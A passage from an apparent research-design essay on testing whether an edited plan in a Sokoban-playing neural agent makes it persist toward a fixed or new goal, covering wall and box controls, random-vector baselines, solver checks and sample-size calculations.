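By the fourth move, going back to the left opening takes four more moves than continuing to the right one. But the two remaining box routes each take eight pushes and two turns, so a preference for short or straight box routes would not favour either. An agent that went back at this point would still have kept the same goal, because the box would reach the same target. Only a return to the short route before the wall appears, or in runs without a wall, would show that the edit had faded.

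A single push against the wall would not show that the agent was executing a fixed plan, because the network might need a few more ticks to replan. The researchers should decide in advance how many steps the agent has to persist, such as ten. They should also check that the path channels have turned negative at the new wall. If the channels have not, the network may be failing to register the wall properly.

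Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found a similar problem in language models. They gave the models feasible or blocked sub-goals on 300 Sokoban boards and sampled eight responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol handed a blocked sub-goal back for replanning only 0.4% of the time, but 94.5% when the prompt also contained relevant facts about the board. This suggests it usually carried on because it had misread the board. But the researchers changed the prompt, not the model's activations, and scored only the next response.

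After the wall appears, the Sokoban agent would most likely switch to another route to the same target. The planted arrows occupy the same channels as ordinary ones, so negative activity from the wall should erase them in the same way. It is harder to predict how often the long route would last until the wall appears, because the short route needs only five arrows and the network could complete it quickly.

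An agent that wandered without settling on anything would fit none of the four hypotheses. The edit might simply have disrupted the network, which Taufeeque and colleagues consider a possible explanation for some of their results. Runs like this need a separate category, or they could be mistaken for a change in the agent's goal.

### Giving the plan a different destination

The planted route leads to the real target, so the agent has little reason to adopt a new goal. A stricter test would plant a route to an ordinary floor square.

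In this level, the researchers could choose the bottom-row square two columns to the right of the target. The planted route would go down through the middle opening and end with a push to the right instead of the left. The new wall would block that opening as before.

If the agent now used the right opening, the box would have to pass over the chosen square on its way to the target. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same moves until the box reaches that square. An agent that had kept its original end would then push the box left twice more, while an agent with the new end would leave it there. The level would still be solvable at that point, so a deadlock could not explain why the agent stopped.

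However, a leftover arrow might explain this. The planted route includes a RIGHT arrow on the square between the chosen square and the target, and that arrow could suppress the LEFT arrow the box now needs. The researchers would have to check that the RIGHT arrow had disappeared before concluding that the agent had a new goal.

### Controls

Runs with the edit but no new wall show how often the planted route lasts long enough to guide the agent. If the agent usually took the short route in these runs, the edit would be too weak for the main test. If it usually completed the long, planted route, the researchers could attribute a change in its behavior to the wall when one was added.

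One control would add the wall without editing the agent's plan. An unedited agent would probably take the short route and never reach the middle opening, so the researchers would have to force its first four moves, add the wall and then let it play on. This control matters because the published tests of added walls used the other group's agent. If the unedited FAR.AI agent could not find the right opening from this position, a failure after an edit would not be evidence of a fixed plan.

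The comparison should use only the levels in which the edited agent reached the middle opening on its own. Those levels may be easier or harder than the rest, so comparing them with the full set could produce a difference unrelated to the edit.

Some runs should also have a new wall in the top right corner, where it blocks none of the three routes. Small changes to obstacles sometimes alter the FAR.AI network's plan for no apparent reason, so the network might change its route even when the wall is not in the way.

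As a control, the researchers would add a random vector to the same channels and squares, scaled to match the total size of the planted change. They would then force the four moves and add the wall. If the agent found the right opening less often than it did without an edit, the disturbance alone would be making replanning harder.

Each level should have its own random vector, so that one unusually effective vector can affect only one result. Bush and colleagues reused each of their random vectors across all 200 levels.

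A failure to reach the target is weak evidence about the edited plan if the new wall or box has left no route. A solver could check whether a route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues already have one that uses A\*, guided by the distance from each box to its nearest target. It takes between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

The researchers should run the solver on the position in which the wall appears, not just on the starting position. Suppose they waited until the agent had pushed the box down into the middle opening, then put a wall directly beneath it. The box would have walls on three sides, and the agent could no longer get below it to push it back up. The level would then be unsolvable, although it would have been solvable if the wall had appeared three moves earlier.

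### Why the editing has to stop

A sustained edit could produce either of the two main results by itself.

If the researchers kept rewriting the long route, they would restore the DOWN arrow above the wall every time the network erased it. The agent might then push against the wall indefinitely, but this would show only that the researchers were still telling it to push down.

Suppressing the short route would cause the opposite problem. If the researchers kept NEVER vectors on it, as Bush and colleagues did, the right opening would be the only attractive way to the target once the wall appeared. The agent would seem to have chosen a new route to the same target, although the edit had removed the alternative. The NEVER vectors would also keep the agent off the short route even if the planted arrows had faded away, so the researchers could miss the fading.

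### A box in place of the wall

A new box in the middle opening would block the planted push just as a wall would, because the agent cannot push two boxes at once. But the agent could move the new box.

The agent could push the first box one square further right, which would leave the agent directly above the new box. It could then put the new box on the target with two pushes down and one to the left. This would take six moves in all, half as many as taking the first box through the right opening. It would change both the route and the box assigned to the target.

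Adding a box would also leave the level with two boxes and one target, so the agent could never get every box onto a target. The solver would find no solution, and the usual definition of success would no longer apply. When Bush and colleagues tested their agent with five or six boxes, they used the same number of targets.

The researchers could restore the match between boxes and targets by putting a second target under the new box. The agent could then leave that box in place and push the first one through the right opening to the original target, which would still take 12 moves. It could also push the new box to the original target and the first box to the new target in the opening, which would take 15 moves. Both solutions put a box on each target, but the second changes which box goes where. The researchers could distinguish them by tracking each box to its final square.

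A new box would also affect the network differently from a wall, because the network starts new arrows beside boxes and targets. The network might change its plan to build new routes, even if the box did not block the planted route. Runs with the new box but no edit would show how much of the change came from the box alone.

Because of these complications, a wall is the better first test. A box would be more useful afterwards, to test whether an edited route also commits the agent to a particular box.

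### How many levels the test needs

Suppose the unedited agent reaches the target after the wall appears in 80% of levels, and the edited agent does so in 60%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If each condition uses a separate set of independent levels, the standard approximation for the number needed per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

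The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. A slightly more conservative version of the formula gives 82, so about 80 levels per condition is a reasonable target.

Rotated and mirrored copies do not count as independent levels. If the agent fails one design because its right opening is hard to find, it will probably fail several of the other seven versions too. The correlation $\rho$ between results from the same design determines how much eight copies are worth:

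$$\text{effective number of levels} = \frac{\text{number of levels}}{1 + 7\rho}$$

| Correlation | What 200 levels from 25 designs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 independent levels |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 1 | 25 |

With 25 independent levels per condition, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 35%. If results from copies of the same design had a correlation of 0.5, the researchers would need 45 designs with eight copies each. The simplest safe choice is 80 different designs. Copies would still help balance the directions, because the FAR.AI network favours down over right when two routes compete. The researchers should average the copies of each design before comparing conditions.

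The test would need more designs if the edit often faded. If the edited agent reached the middle opening in only half of them, 160 designs would yield about 80 usable results. Running the same designs in every condition could reduce the number needed, because results could then be compared within each design.

Finding out whether the result applies to other networks would require testing more agents rather than more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues have four more DRC(3,3) agents with similar path channels, so the researchers could repeat the test on those.
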